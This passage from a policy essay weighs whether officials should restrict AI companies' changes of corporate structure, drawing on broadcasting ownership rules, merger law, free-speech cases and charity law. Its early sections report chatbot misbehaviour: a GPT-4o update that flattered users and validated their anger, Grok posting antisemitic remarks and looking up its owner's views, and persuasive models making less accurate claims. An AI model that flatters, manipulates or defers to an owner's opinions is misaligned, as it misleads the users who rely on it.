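Some companies publish the principles behind these choices. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should be objective by default and should not steer users towards an agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should respect users' ability to reach their own conclusions and, by default, should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Each company wrote its own document and can revise it at any time. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated aims, but they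 cannot tell from these documents how faithfully the training follows those aims.

Companies also give a finished model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. They can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how much these choices matter. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o that appeared to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, a bigger gain than they predicted from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. The share of its claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted either result. Instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told the newer version to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of its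 claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' poor ideas and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements and user trials looked good.

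Users noticed that change because it was extreme. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how companies choose these settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok answers many questions in public on X, so mistakes in its instructions quickly become visible. In February 2025 users discovered that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it.

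On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

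The most serious episode came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. In its apology, xAI blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people. xAI said this led Grok to repeat extremist views from those posts, and that the underlying model was not at fault.

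In the same week, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions and so looked for those of its company or owner. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

xAI's explanations attribute these episodes to employees or to technical errors, and outsiders cannot check them fully. Musk's own part is clearer in another case from July, which The New York Times reported. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. One man's objection had apparently changed what a chatbot told the public on a contested question. Nobody has measured whether any of these episodes changed readers' opinions.

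### Resistance, limited exposure and competition

Some experiments have found weaker effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor making it interactive clearly improved on a generic AI message. The larger 2025 experiments also found that tailoring adds little, less than half a point on average, but they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Their finding on conversation deserves more weight because they were larger. But a chatbot's advantage over existing campaign methods may be small. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, found a chatbot and a video of a human advocate about equally persuasive.

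Users also become warier when they suspect bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their party. Those who read the strongest version of this warning argued back more, and their opinions changed 28% less, though most of the effect remained. The experiment also shows that influence can be beneficial, since ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists.

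The effect on a whole population is limited by how many people discuss politics with chatbots. If 13% of voters each had one political conversation with a chatbot, every chatbot pushed in the same direction, and each conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Most political conversations would probably shift opinions less than this, because ordinary chatbots are not trying to persuade and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes debating a policy.

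Competition also gives users some protection. Someone who distrusts Grok can switch to Claude or ChatGPT, and rival campaigns can each use AI. No developer has a monopoly on persuasive models either, since researchers in the 2025 experiments made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. However, competitors do not necessarily offer different views. Potter and colleagues found the same political lean in models from three companies. Hackenburg and colleagues add in their 2026 study that even when both sides of a contest have equal access to AI, developers can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

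### Established effects and inferences

Controlled experiments have shown that a chatbot instructed to persuade can change opinions within minutes, though most of the change is gone within months. They have also shown that biased writing suggestions shift the opinions of people who do not notice the bias. There is good evidence that chatbots have changed everyday speech, but it covers particular words and mainly one kind of podcast. The evidence that chatbot sycophancy affects users is solid for what they think and intend immediately after a conversation. The Grok and GPT-4o episodes show that a few people inside a company can quickly change what a chatbot tells very large numbers of users.

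The claim that any AI company has shifted a country's politics or made its culture more uniform is still an inference. It depends mainly on what happens when people use the same chatbot every week for years, but nearly all the experiments involved only one session or a few. The total effect will stay small if the effect of each conversation fades before the next, but if the effects accumulate, a slight slant in a model with over a billion weekly users could matter more than any shift measured so far.

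## What is the case for constraining changes of structure?

Campaigners and scholars give four reasons for letting officials refuse changes in an AI company's corporate form or attach conditions to them. The reasons concern people whom a catastrophe could harm, people who relied on the company's promises, property that donors gave to a charity, and the possibility that chatbots could change a whole culture, though nobody yet knows how much.

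### Cultural power

Several authors have each made part of the argument from cultural power. Put together, it runs:

1. A few companies' chatbots influence what very large numbers of people read, write and believe.
2. Whoever controls one of these companies decides how its chatbot behaves.
3. A company's corporate form determines who controls it.
4. Officials should therefore have a say when a change of form would put different people in control.

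Tech Policy Press' *How LLM alignment can help counteract Big Tech's centralization of power* compares the struggle over language models with earlier ones over printing, radio and search engines, and treats Grok's behaviour as a sign that companies could shape answers for political ends. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition, blames recent changes in state corporate law for giving a few individuals more power over AI companies and leaving pension funds and other shareholders with less. Dragomir's *Who Owns the Answer* (2026) offers media regulators a way to assess pluralism, the range of independent voices available to the public, when automated systems select and summarise much of what people read.

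The argument is weakest where it assumes that whoever controls a company decides how its chatbot behaves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that shareholders and the Trust choose Anthropic's directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to train and moderate Claude. A change at the top could therefore take years to affect the product. Conversely, Grok's instructions changed overnight in 2025, and GPT-4o became sycophantic, without any change in who controlled xAI or OpenAI. A regulator's veto over corporate structure would not have applied in either case. Corporate structure can, however, affect whether anyone inside the company is able to overrule a founder who dislikes the chatbot's answers.

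Even someone who worries about cultural power may prefer a different remedy. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke (2025) notes that chatbots look up recent events through search engines, and that Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. Rival developers must therefore depend on Google or give worse answers about the news. Stucke proposes antitrust reform, partly through state legislation, which would not change corporate form.

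### Ownership rules in American broadcasting

Governments have acted on a similar argument about broadcasters and newspapers for decades. Under the US Communications Act, nobody may take over a broadcast licence, or a company that holds one, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". This prior approval requirement covers shifts of voting control within a company as well as sales. A similar rule for AI developers could have required Anthropic's founders to seek approval before they took a majority of the general vote.

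The FCC also limited how many television stations one owner could hold. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), the July draft of an order that the agency adopted in August, gives the nationwide limit as three stations in 1941, five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984. A year later the FCC added a ceiling of 25% of the national audience. Congress raised it to 35% in 1996 and settled on 39% in 2004, after the FCC had tried to allow 45%. The aims were local programming, competition, a range of viewpoints and, in the FCC's original phrase, avoiding "concentration of control".

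On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted 2 to 1 to abolish the national limit on TV ownership and judge each deal on its merits. The FCC (2026) argued that broadcasters could not compete with digital platforms, which reach the whole country without any such limit. Gomez (2026) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that only Congress could remove a limit it had set by statute. Jacobson (2026) reports in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* that opponents have challenged the decision in two federal appeals courts.

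There is little evidence of what the national limit achieved. According to the FCC's draft order, the agency has thought the limit unnecessary for viewpoint diversity since 1984, because viewers' choice depends on who owns the stations in their area, whether or not the same owner has others elsewhere. Gomez replies that large station groups increasingly dictate what their local stations show. In autumn 2025 Nexstar, one of the largest, ordered its ABC stations to drop Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over remarks about the murdered activist Charlie Kirk, then backed down after an outcry, according to KIOS's *FCC approves merger of local television owners Nexstar and Tegna* (2026).

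Better evidence comes from a 2019 study by the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, which compared stations that the Sinclair group had bought with others in the same markets. The Sinclair stations shifted time from local news to national politics and moved to the right, so a change of owner can change content. But Sinclair bought them while the national limit was in force, which suggests that a limit on size does little to control what an owner does with the stations it may own.

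Prior approval has not been a reliable barrier either. In March 2026 the FCC, which could have refused the deal, waived the limit so that Nexstar could buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion, creating a group of 265 stations. Eight state attorneys general, who had no power to refuse the deal, sued under antitrust law, as did the satellite company DirecTV. In April a federal judge ordered Nexstar and Tegna to stay separate for the time being.

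American courts also expect regulators to keep the reasons for their rules up to date. The FCC must review most of its ownership rules every four years, and in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* an appeals court repeated that these reviews are meant to prevent rules from surviving through inertia. The court struck down a ban on owning two of the top four stations in a market because the FCC had relied on outdated reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eighth Circuit Nixes Some FCC Broadcast Station Ownership Rules* (2025). A limit on the ownership of AI companies could fail for the same reason if it relied on experiments with old chatbots.

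### The British and European tests

Broadcasters need a licence to use public airwaves, so a government can set terms when it grants one. AI companies need no licence to operate a chatbot. British media merger law is a closer precedent because it also covers newspapers, which need no licence either. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a minister can intervene in a media merger to protect accurate news, the free expression of opinion, or a sufficient variety of people in control of the media. After taking advice from the competition authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, the minister can refuse the merger or attach conditions.

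The most prominent use of the test concerned Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox, which wanted to buy all of the broadcaster Sky. In 2018 the competition authority concluded that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. Ministers were therefore ready to allow it on condition that Fox sold Sky News to Disney, which would have kept the channel out of the family's hands. The condition became unnecessary when Comcast outbid Fox for Sky.

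The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires news media to publish who owns them. It also goes beyond monitoring by requiring every member state to have rules for assessing mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism or editorial independence, including their effects online. The act does not oblige states to block mergers that fail the assessment. Its effects are not yet known, but media concentration in Europe has kept growing despite earlier national rules. *Between the cracks*, an article on blind spots in these rules, argues that large platforms have gained power over opinion through their algorithms and infrastructure as well as their wealth. Chatbots would probably fall outside the act's definition of a media service unless they act as a publisher with editorial responsibility.

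These laws support the idea that officials may ask who controls an influential medium. But they support only part of the argument, because the British and European tests apply to mergers. Neither test would normally apply if a newspaper's founder gave himself a special class of shares without a merger.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a rule based on cultural power would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech. The main obstacle is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but its majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views.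 The argument from cultural power has a similar aim.

The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards about content. Chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit that category well, because both companies publish detailed principles for what their models should say. A company that shapes its model's values more deliberately strengthens both the reason to ask who controls the company and its own claim that the model's answers are the company's speech.

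Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida provisionally declined to treat them as speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit that a mother brought against Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself.

Defenders of ownership rules reply that deciding who may own a medium is different from deciding what it may publish. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, when it upheld an FCC ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Neither ruling applies easily to AI companies, because the first relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies and the second on the risk that a foreign adversary would collect Americans' data. The Court also stressed that its reasoning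 in the TikTok case was narrow.

A second reply is to concede that the danger to speech is greatest when an official can refuse a change for almost any reason, as the FCC now can with television deals above the old limit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership* (2026), critics fear that the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, will use the new discretion to reward owners friendly to President Trump. In April the FCC called for an early review of the licences of Disney's eight stations, a day after Trump demanded that ABC, which Disney owns, dismiss Kimmel. An official who could veto an AI company's share structure would have similar leverage over the company's chatbot.

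Fixed criteria would reduce that danger. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a city's permit system for newspaper racks because the mayor had no clear standards to follow. A rule that every large developer must give notice of a change, or keep a majority of independent directors, would leave an official little room to punish an unwelcome opinion. An official would have far more room under a rule that allowed only changes "in the public interest". Fixed criteria therefore help to defend narrow rules on form but not an open-ended veto, which is the policy the argument from cultural power most naturally supports. The other three arguments don't depend on what chatbots say, so they are easier to defend in an American court.

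### Harm to outsiders

Anthropic made the second argument itself when it explained why it had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Former OpenAI employees made it more bluntly. Nisan Stiennon, who signed the April 2025 letter against the restructuring, said the company might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", as NBC DFW reported. The argument is:

1. A catastrophe that an AI model caused would fall mostly on people outside the company.
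2. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so a release can be a good bet for them and a bad one for everyone else.
3. A person or body that can refuse such a release, and has no share in its profits, protects outsiders.
4. A company should therefore need consent to remove that protection.

Shareholders can profit on average from a risk whose expected damage to everyone is far larger than their gain. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a new model would add $15 billion in profit but has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so they come out $5 billion ahead on average. The expected damage to everyone is $100 billion.

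The example overstates the conflict for some investors. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would lose heavily on its other holdings in such a disaster, and founders would live through it too. But the conflict remains for anyone whose wealth is concentrated in the company. The law also gives investors more influence, because only shareholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against the public benefit.

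OpenAI's and Anthropic's first tests provide little evidence on whether independent bodies actually refuse dangerous releases. A larger problem with the case for constraining changes is that a rule about changes protects only the safeguards companies already have. Meta has no independent body that could stop a release, so it could comply without doing anything, while OpenAI would need permission to alter a committee it chose to create. If the purpose is to protect outsiders, the argument supports requiring a safeguard from every developer of dangerous models. Requiring consent to changes would then stop companies from removing that safeguard. Regulators could instead govern conduct by requiring outside approval of the most dangerous releases, whatever the company's structure.

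### Kept promises

The argument from kept promises concerns how a company obtained trust and money:

1. A company promised that its structure would keep it faithful to a public purpose.
2. Donors, employees and governments acted on that promise.
3. A company that has benefited from a promise should not be free to drop it when it becomes expensive.
4. Officials should therefore hold the company to the structure, or at least control how it leaves it.

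Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and repeatedly benefited from doing so, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. In 2017 Sam Altman explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it called itself committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world might change. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the structure kept the company focused on its long-term mission. He listed five safeguards, including the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, both of which OpenAI later gave up. Lawfare wrote that OpenAI had "effectively made a deal" with California and Delaware to put its mission above profit.

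The hardest part to prove is that people relied on the promise. Donors gave money, but the only one to take the matter to trial, Elon Musk, sued too late. Some recruits surely chose OpenAI for its mission, and former employees were prominent among the letter's signatories, but current employees gained ordinary shares from the change. It is also hard to show that any legislator held back from regulating OpenAI because of what Altman said about its structure.

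The argument from promises also applies only to what a company actually promised. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that stockholders could override the Trust, which warned readers that the arrangement might not last. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic, and hardly at all to Meta.

### Assets given to charity

The last argument has the oldest legal basis:

1. Donors gave money to a nonprofit for a stated public purpose.
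2. The nonprofit's control of a business that grew from those gifts is part of what it holds for that purpose.
3. A nonprofit may not let its property pass into private hands in a way that defeats the purpose.
4. Officials must therefore be able to stop a change that would do so.

The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 included LatinoProsperity and the California Teamsters, a labour organisation. It warned that the profits from AI and control of a powerful technology would go to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees", according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it was not selling the nonprofit and was "doubling down" on its work.

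Both sides accept that charity law applies, but they disagree about whether money can replace control. There is a precedent for thinking it can. In 1996 California regulators let Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, complete its conversion into a for-profit company after the value of the business, more than $3 billion, went to two new health foundations. A foundation can promote health by making grants, so the exchange arguably still served the original purpose.

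Not For Private Gain argued that safe AGI is different, and compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The campaign added that under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged its existing financial interest for shares of equal value and been paid nothing for giving up its control of the company.

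The comparison is persuasive only if the nonprofit would use its power. Its record before 2025 gives little reassurance that it would, and a charity that never overrules its business might do more good with $130 billion and no control. But a nonprofit that sells control of a leading developer probably cannot get it back, though it can raise more money. That is a good reason for officials to insist that it keep control, even if its present directors make little use of it.

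### Which developers are covered, and when disclosure is enough

Disclosure works when the people who receive the information can do something with it. The table applies that test to each argument.

| Argument | Developers it covers | Who could act on disclosure | Tool it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural power | Every developer with a very large audience | Users can switch; journalists and researchers can test the chatbot | Disclosure and notice, perhaps fixed rules on form |
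| Harm to outsiders | Every developer of models that could cause a catastrophe | Almost nobody who would be harmed | A required safeguard, with consent needed to remove it |
| Kept promises | Developers that made specific promises, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic | Employees can leave; donors can sue if they learn in time | Advance notice, and a veto where reliance cannot be undone |
| Charitable assets | OpenAI, the only former charity among the five large American developers | The attorney general, since a charity has no shareholders | A veto, or a credible power to sue |

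The broadest argument for constraints concerns AI companies' cultural power, and disclosure would answer much of it. A user who learns that one man controls Grok's owner can switch to another chatbot. Disclosure helps less if all the leading chatbots lean the same way, or if a company's agents become so embedded in a user's work that it is hard to switch.

A person who might die in a catastrophe has no comparable choice. That person could learn from Anthropic's prospectus how the seventh director is chosen, but could not influence the appointment. Harm to outsiders is therefore the best reason for constraining companies that have never been charities, even though no official currently has the power to constrain a company's corporate form for that reason.

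Where a company has made promises about its structure, when a regulator can act matters more than how much power it has. xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation more than a year before the public learned of it. Three months' warning would have let employees and customers object or leave beforehand. A veto is reasonable when a warning would come too late to help, as it would for donors whose gifts a company has already spent building its technology.

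The fourth argument requires no new statute, because charity law already gives attorneys general a way to stop a conversion. However, the argument applies only to OpenAI.

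## What is the case for leaving companies free to change structure?

Seven arguments support leaving decisions about corporate structure to a company's directors and shareholders. Five are mainly objections to a regulatory veto and are compatible with requiring disclosure or advance notice. The other two, that oversight falls on too few companies and that other rules already address the harm, are also objections to monitoring.

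### Raising money

AI developers need far more money than donors will give. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By December 2024, large companies were spending hundreds of billions on AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". At the time, OpenAI capped investors' returns, and its directors could not directly consider investors' interests. Rivals with ordinary shares could offer investors better terms. On this argument, if officials had refused any change, the nonprofit would have kept control of a developer that could no longer keep up with rivals, and would have lost its influence over AGI anyway.

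Investors wrote a change of structure into their contracts with OpenAI. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion and could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, a newsletter citing documents seen by The New York Times, reported that the money would otherwise become debt. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead another round, but it could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year (Fortune, 2025).

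Professor Dorff of UCLA doubted that capping returns at 100 times the money invested deterred anyone from investing. Engadget also cited a 2023 report that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Dorff's doubt is most plausible for early investors. OpenAI had expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and someone investing at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion might well have found one restrictive.

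OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have given investors ordinary shares and ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI made only the first change, and investors still funded the company. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalization, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors evidently did not require the Foundation to give up its power over the board. But OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month by then, so they might have accepted almost any structure, and nobody can know whether they would have paid more if the Foundation had given up that power.

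The need for capital was thus a good reason to let OpenAI issue ordinary shares, but not to let the nonprofit give up control. The attorneys general made roughly the same distinction. The need for capital is also a reason to avoid slow reviews, since missing SoftBank's deadline could have cost OpenAI $10 billion. But companies agree to such deadlines themselves and can then present them to a regulator as a reason to hurry. Investors still make funding conditional. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in the March 2026 round, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A short notice period would rarely endanger this kind of funding, but a review with no time limit could.

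### Oversight of former charities only

OpenAI had to bargain with two attorneys general to change its structure because it began as a charity. Meta has never faced such a review, and Anthropic and xAI changed who controlled them without one. OpenAI had promised the most, so it met the most resistance. A founder who noticed this might avoid the nonprofit form, and a policy meant to protect companies' missions would then reduce the number of companies that commit to a mission.

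Supporters of review reply that it comes in exchange for benefits other companies do not receive. Donors to a charity can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the law requires the assets to stay in charitable use. For this reason, the nonprofit experts Fortune (2024) interviewed expected both the tax authorities and the two states to scrutinize OpenAI's plan.

No published study appears to have tested whether founders avoid the nonprofit form because attorneys general might review a later change of structure. The best-known cases, Anthropic and xAI, are not evidence of this because they chose their forms in 2021 and 2023, before the attorneys general began examining OpenAI. Both became benefit corporations, although nothing obliged them to adopt a public purpose. Founders also have a much simpler reason to avoid the nonprofit form, since a nonprofit cannot sell shares. The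 prospect of a review many years later probably adds little to that.

Leniency could also create bad incentives. Meta urged California's attorney general to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, arguing that approval would encourage start-ups to enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable (Reuters, *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*, 2024). Nobody has counted how many sincere founders a strict policy might deter, or how many people who never meant to run a charity a lax one might attract.

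The argument that constraints discourage companies from adopting safeguards is more convincing against new rules than against existing charity law. If a company needed an official's consent to drop public benefit status or dissolve a trust, adopting either safeguard would mean accepting permanent supervision, while companies that had never adopted one would remain free to do as they liked. Elon Musk might never have made xAI a benefit corporation on those terms. A duty merely to report such changes would discourage founders less, but it would still fall only on companies that had made a commitment. Lawmakers could meet this objection by applying a rule to every developer above a certain size or level of model capability, so that Meta would face the same duty as OpenAI.

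### What regulators know about company boards

Many corporate law scholars think the state should offer companies standard terms and let them choose others. Easterbrook and Fischel (1991) gave the best-known statement of this enabling theory in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law*. They treat a company as a set of contracts between the people who run it and the people who finance it. Investors pay less for shares with poor terms, so founders lose money on a bad design and have a reason to choose a good one. A regulator doesn't lose money by choosing badly and usually knows less about the business. Romano (1993) argued in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* that American states compete for incorporations and that this competition generally improves the rules for shareholders.

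The history of AI companies gives this argument some support. OpenAI designed its own capped-profit company in 2019, saying that no existing structure struck the right balance, and replaced that design less than seven years later. Anthropic's lawyers knew that its Trust was untested, so they included a way for stockholders to change it. Experts can expect to make mistakes when they design a new structure, and a company that needs permission to fix them will do so more slowly. It is also unclear whether officials design boards better, since the attorneys general accepted an almost complete overlap between the Foundation's board and the PBC's.

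Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that the argument depends on the contracting parties bearing the harmful effects of their agreement. AI companies fail this condition in the most important case, when their models harm outsiders. SpaceX's investors could pay less for their shares because Musk would outvote them, but a person harmed by a future Grok model would have had no part in that deal. Founders may know best which structure will make their company valuable, but they may not know or care which one is best for people outside it.

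A regulator can use a power of approval without designing a company's structure. An official who asks why the nonprofit's control of OpenAI should end is holding the company to its own public account of its design, and doesn't need a theory of the ideal board. However, the official still has to judge whether conditions have changed enough to justify ending that control, and a company under financial pressure will always be able to offer reasons.

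The enabling theory opposes required corporate forms and regulatory vetoes, but it supports disclosure, because investors can only price terms they know about. Outsiders could not properly price the risk to Anthropic's Trust, for example, while the terms for overriding it were private.

### Rules on testing, incidents and liability

To reduce the risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid, for example, a legislature can require developers to test for that ability, report incidents, and compensate victims. Such rules apply to every developer whatever its legal form, and some states have begun to adopt them. They also give shareholders a reason to care about safety, since failures would cost them money. With these rules in place, regulators would have little reason to examine who appoints the directors.

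OpenAI's first year under its conditions supports leaving companies free to change structure, since California relied on general law when it sued over the Hugging Face attack. A rule on testing or publishing a chatbot's instructions could also have applied to the changes to Grok in 2025.

Liability and testing rules have weaknesses too. A court awards compensation after the harm, and it cannot collect more than the company owns. That limit matters little for a defective product, but a great deal for a disaster that costs ten times what the company is worth. Tests are designed to find dangers that somebody has already thought of. A committee inside the company could, in principle, notice a new danger and act before a rule exists, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not seem to have done so before the Hugging Face attack. Testing rules also do not protect property that donors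 gave to a charity.

Companies also influence which substitutes for structural regulation governments adopt. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He argued that federal bodies could run tests that a state could not, including tests that need access to sensitive information, and warned that a liability regime might push smaller developers out of California. Some of this is reasonable, since duplicate tests waste effort. But a company weakens its case for regulating conduct instead of structure if it also asks for light regulation of conduct.

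About two months before the recapitalization, Lehane described OpenAI in his letter as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity." The letter did not otherwise discuss corporate form, but he used the company's non-profit status as a reason to trust it. He would have had no reason to mention that status if corporate form did not matter to how officials should treat a developer.

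This argument goes further than the other six, because if rules on conduct were adequate, even a duty to report changes of structure would be unnecessary. But those rules are too new for anyone to know whether they are adequate, and reporting is a small burden.

### Bargaining over a television merger

An official who can refuse a change can ask for something in return for allowing it. The company may agree to demands the official has no legal power to impose, because refusing would hurt it more than complying. An American example is the FCC's 2025 review of the $8 billion purchase of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, by Skydance, a film producer run by David Ellison.

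While the FCC was reviewing the merger of Skydance and Paramount, which owned CBS, Donald Trump was suing CBS as a private individual. He claimed that its news programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election, to make her look better. The Center for American Rights, a law firm that complains to the FCC about broadcasters, asked the agency to approve the merger only if the companies made commitments on ideological bias and hiring. In January 2025 Paramount and Skydance answered that a condition about viewpoints would displace CBS's editorial judgement and be an attack on the First Amendment.

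By late July, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle Trump's suit (Michigan Public, 2025). On 22 July Skydance wrote to the FCC, promising that the merged company's programmes would reflect views from across the political spectrum and that CBS's reporting would be fair, unbiased and fact-based. It also promised to have an ombudsman evaluate complaints of bias for at least two years and to end Paramount's diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had called ending such programmes a prerequisite for approving any merger, according to The Spokesman-Review. The FCC approved the deal on 24 July by two votes to one.

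The FCC majority maintained that nothing improper had happened. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the agency had found no material harm to the public interest, and Skydance would invest $1.5 billion in a heavily indebted company. The FCC called Trump's lawsuit unrelated to the review and Skydance's commitments voluntary. It also noted that it had accepted a similar mechanism against editorial bias when Comcast bought NBC Universal in 2011. Carr, quoted by the FCC (2025), said that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that Skydance's promises would begin to earn that trust back. Trusty (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Trusty on FCC Approval of Merger*, saw "the free market at work" and no government intervention.

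In her dissent, Gomez accused the FCC of using its power to pressure Paramount into a private settlement and of imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". In December 2025, after reports that CBS had delayed a *60 Minutes* segment, she wrote in *FCC Commissioner Gomez on Alarming Reports of Editorial Interference at 60 Minutes* (Gomez, 2025) that the FCC had withheld approval "to extract sweeping concessions".

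No public document proves that the settlement was made in exchange for approval, but the FCC's order supports much of the rest of Gomez's case. When several unions asked the FCC to require minimum amounts of work by their members, it replied that the First Amendment and the Communications Act barred it from requiring any level of union-made content, and that other agencies generally handled labour matters. In the same order, it counted Skydance's promises about the viewpoints in its programmes, and about its own hiring and training, as serving the public interest. A footnote describes the approval as "not conditional", while the conclusion makes the FCC's findings "subject to the commitments". Two weeks later, Carr said the agency was in a "trust-but-verify posture" about compliance (Communications Daily, 2025). The FCC thus obtained promises about news coverage that it almost certainly could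 not have ordered.

The usual remedies worked poorly. The FCC's standard requires a benefit to be verifiable, connected to the transaction and felt by consumers, yet the bargain still covered the diversity programmes. The two companies had little reason to appeal against an approval they wanted, and the agency found that none of the objectors had legal standing as a party to the case. Publication helped, because anyone can read the commitments and the dissent.

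An AI company that needed approval for a new class of shares would be similarly exposed. An official could ask for a friendlier chatbot, a data centre in the right district or the end of a lawsuit. California has already obtained a mild version of this, OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state. The attorneys general published their terms, and most of what they asked for related to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The law they were enforcing encouraged that, but a standard as broad as "the public interest" would not.

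The argument weighs heavily against a discretionary veto and in favor of narrow criteria, deadlines and a ban on unrelated conditions. Monitoring carries less risk because the company can go ahead without the official's approval, but an open investigation can still put pressure on it. Carr, for example, named a pending complaint about the *60 Minutes* interview as one of the FCC's ways of checking Skydance's compliance.

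### Competitors who join in

A review gives rivals a chance to delay a competitor and damage its reputation. Meta was competing with OpenAI for users and engineers when it wrote to California's attorney general in December 2024. The letter supported Musk's effort to block OpenAI's for-profit conversion, according to Maginative's *Meta Asks California AG to Halt OpenAI’s For-Profit Shift*. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's warning about start-ups that would be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable".

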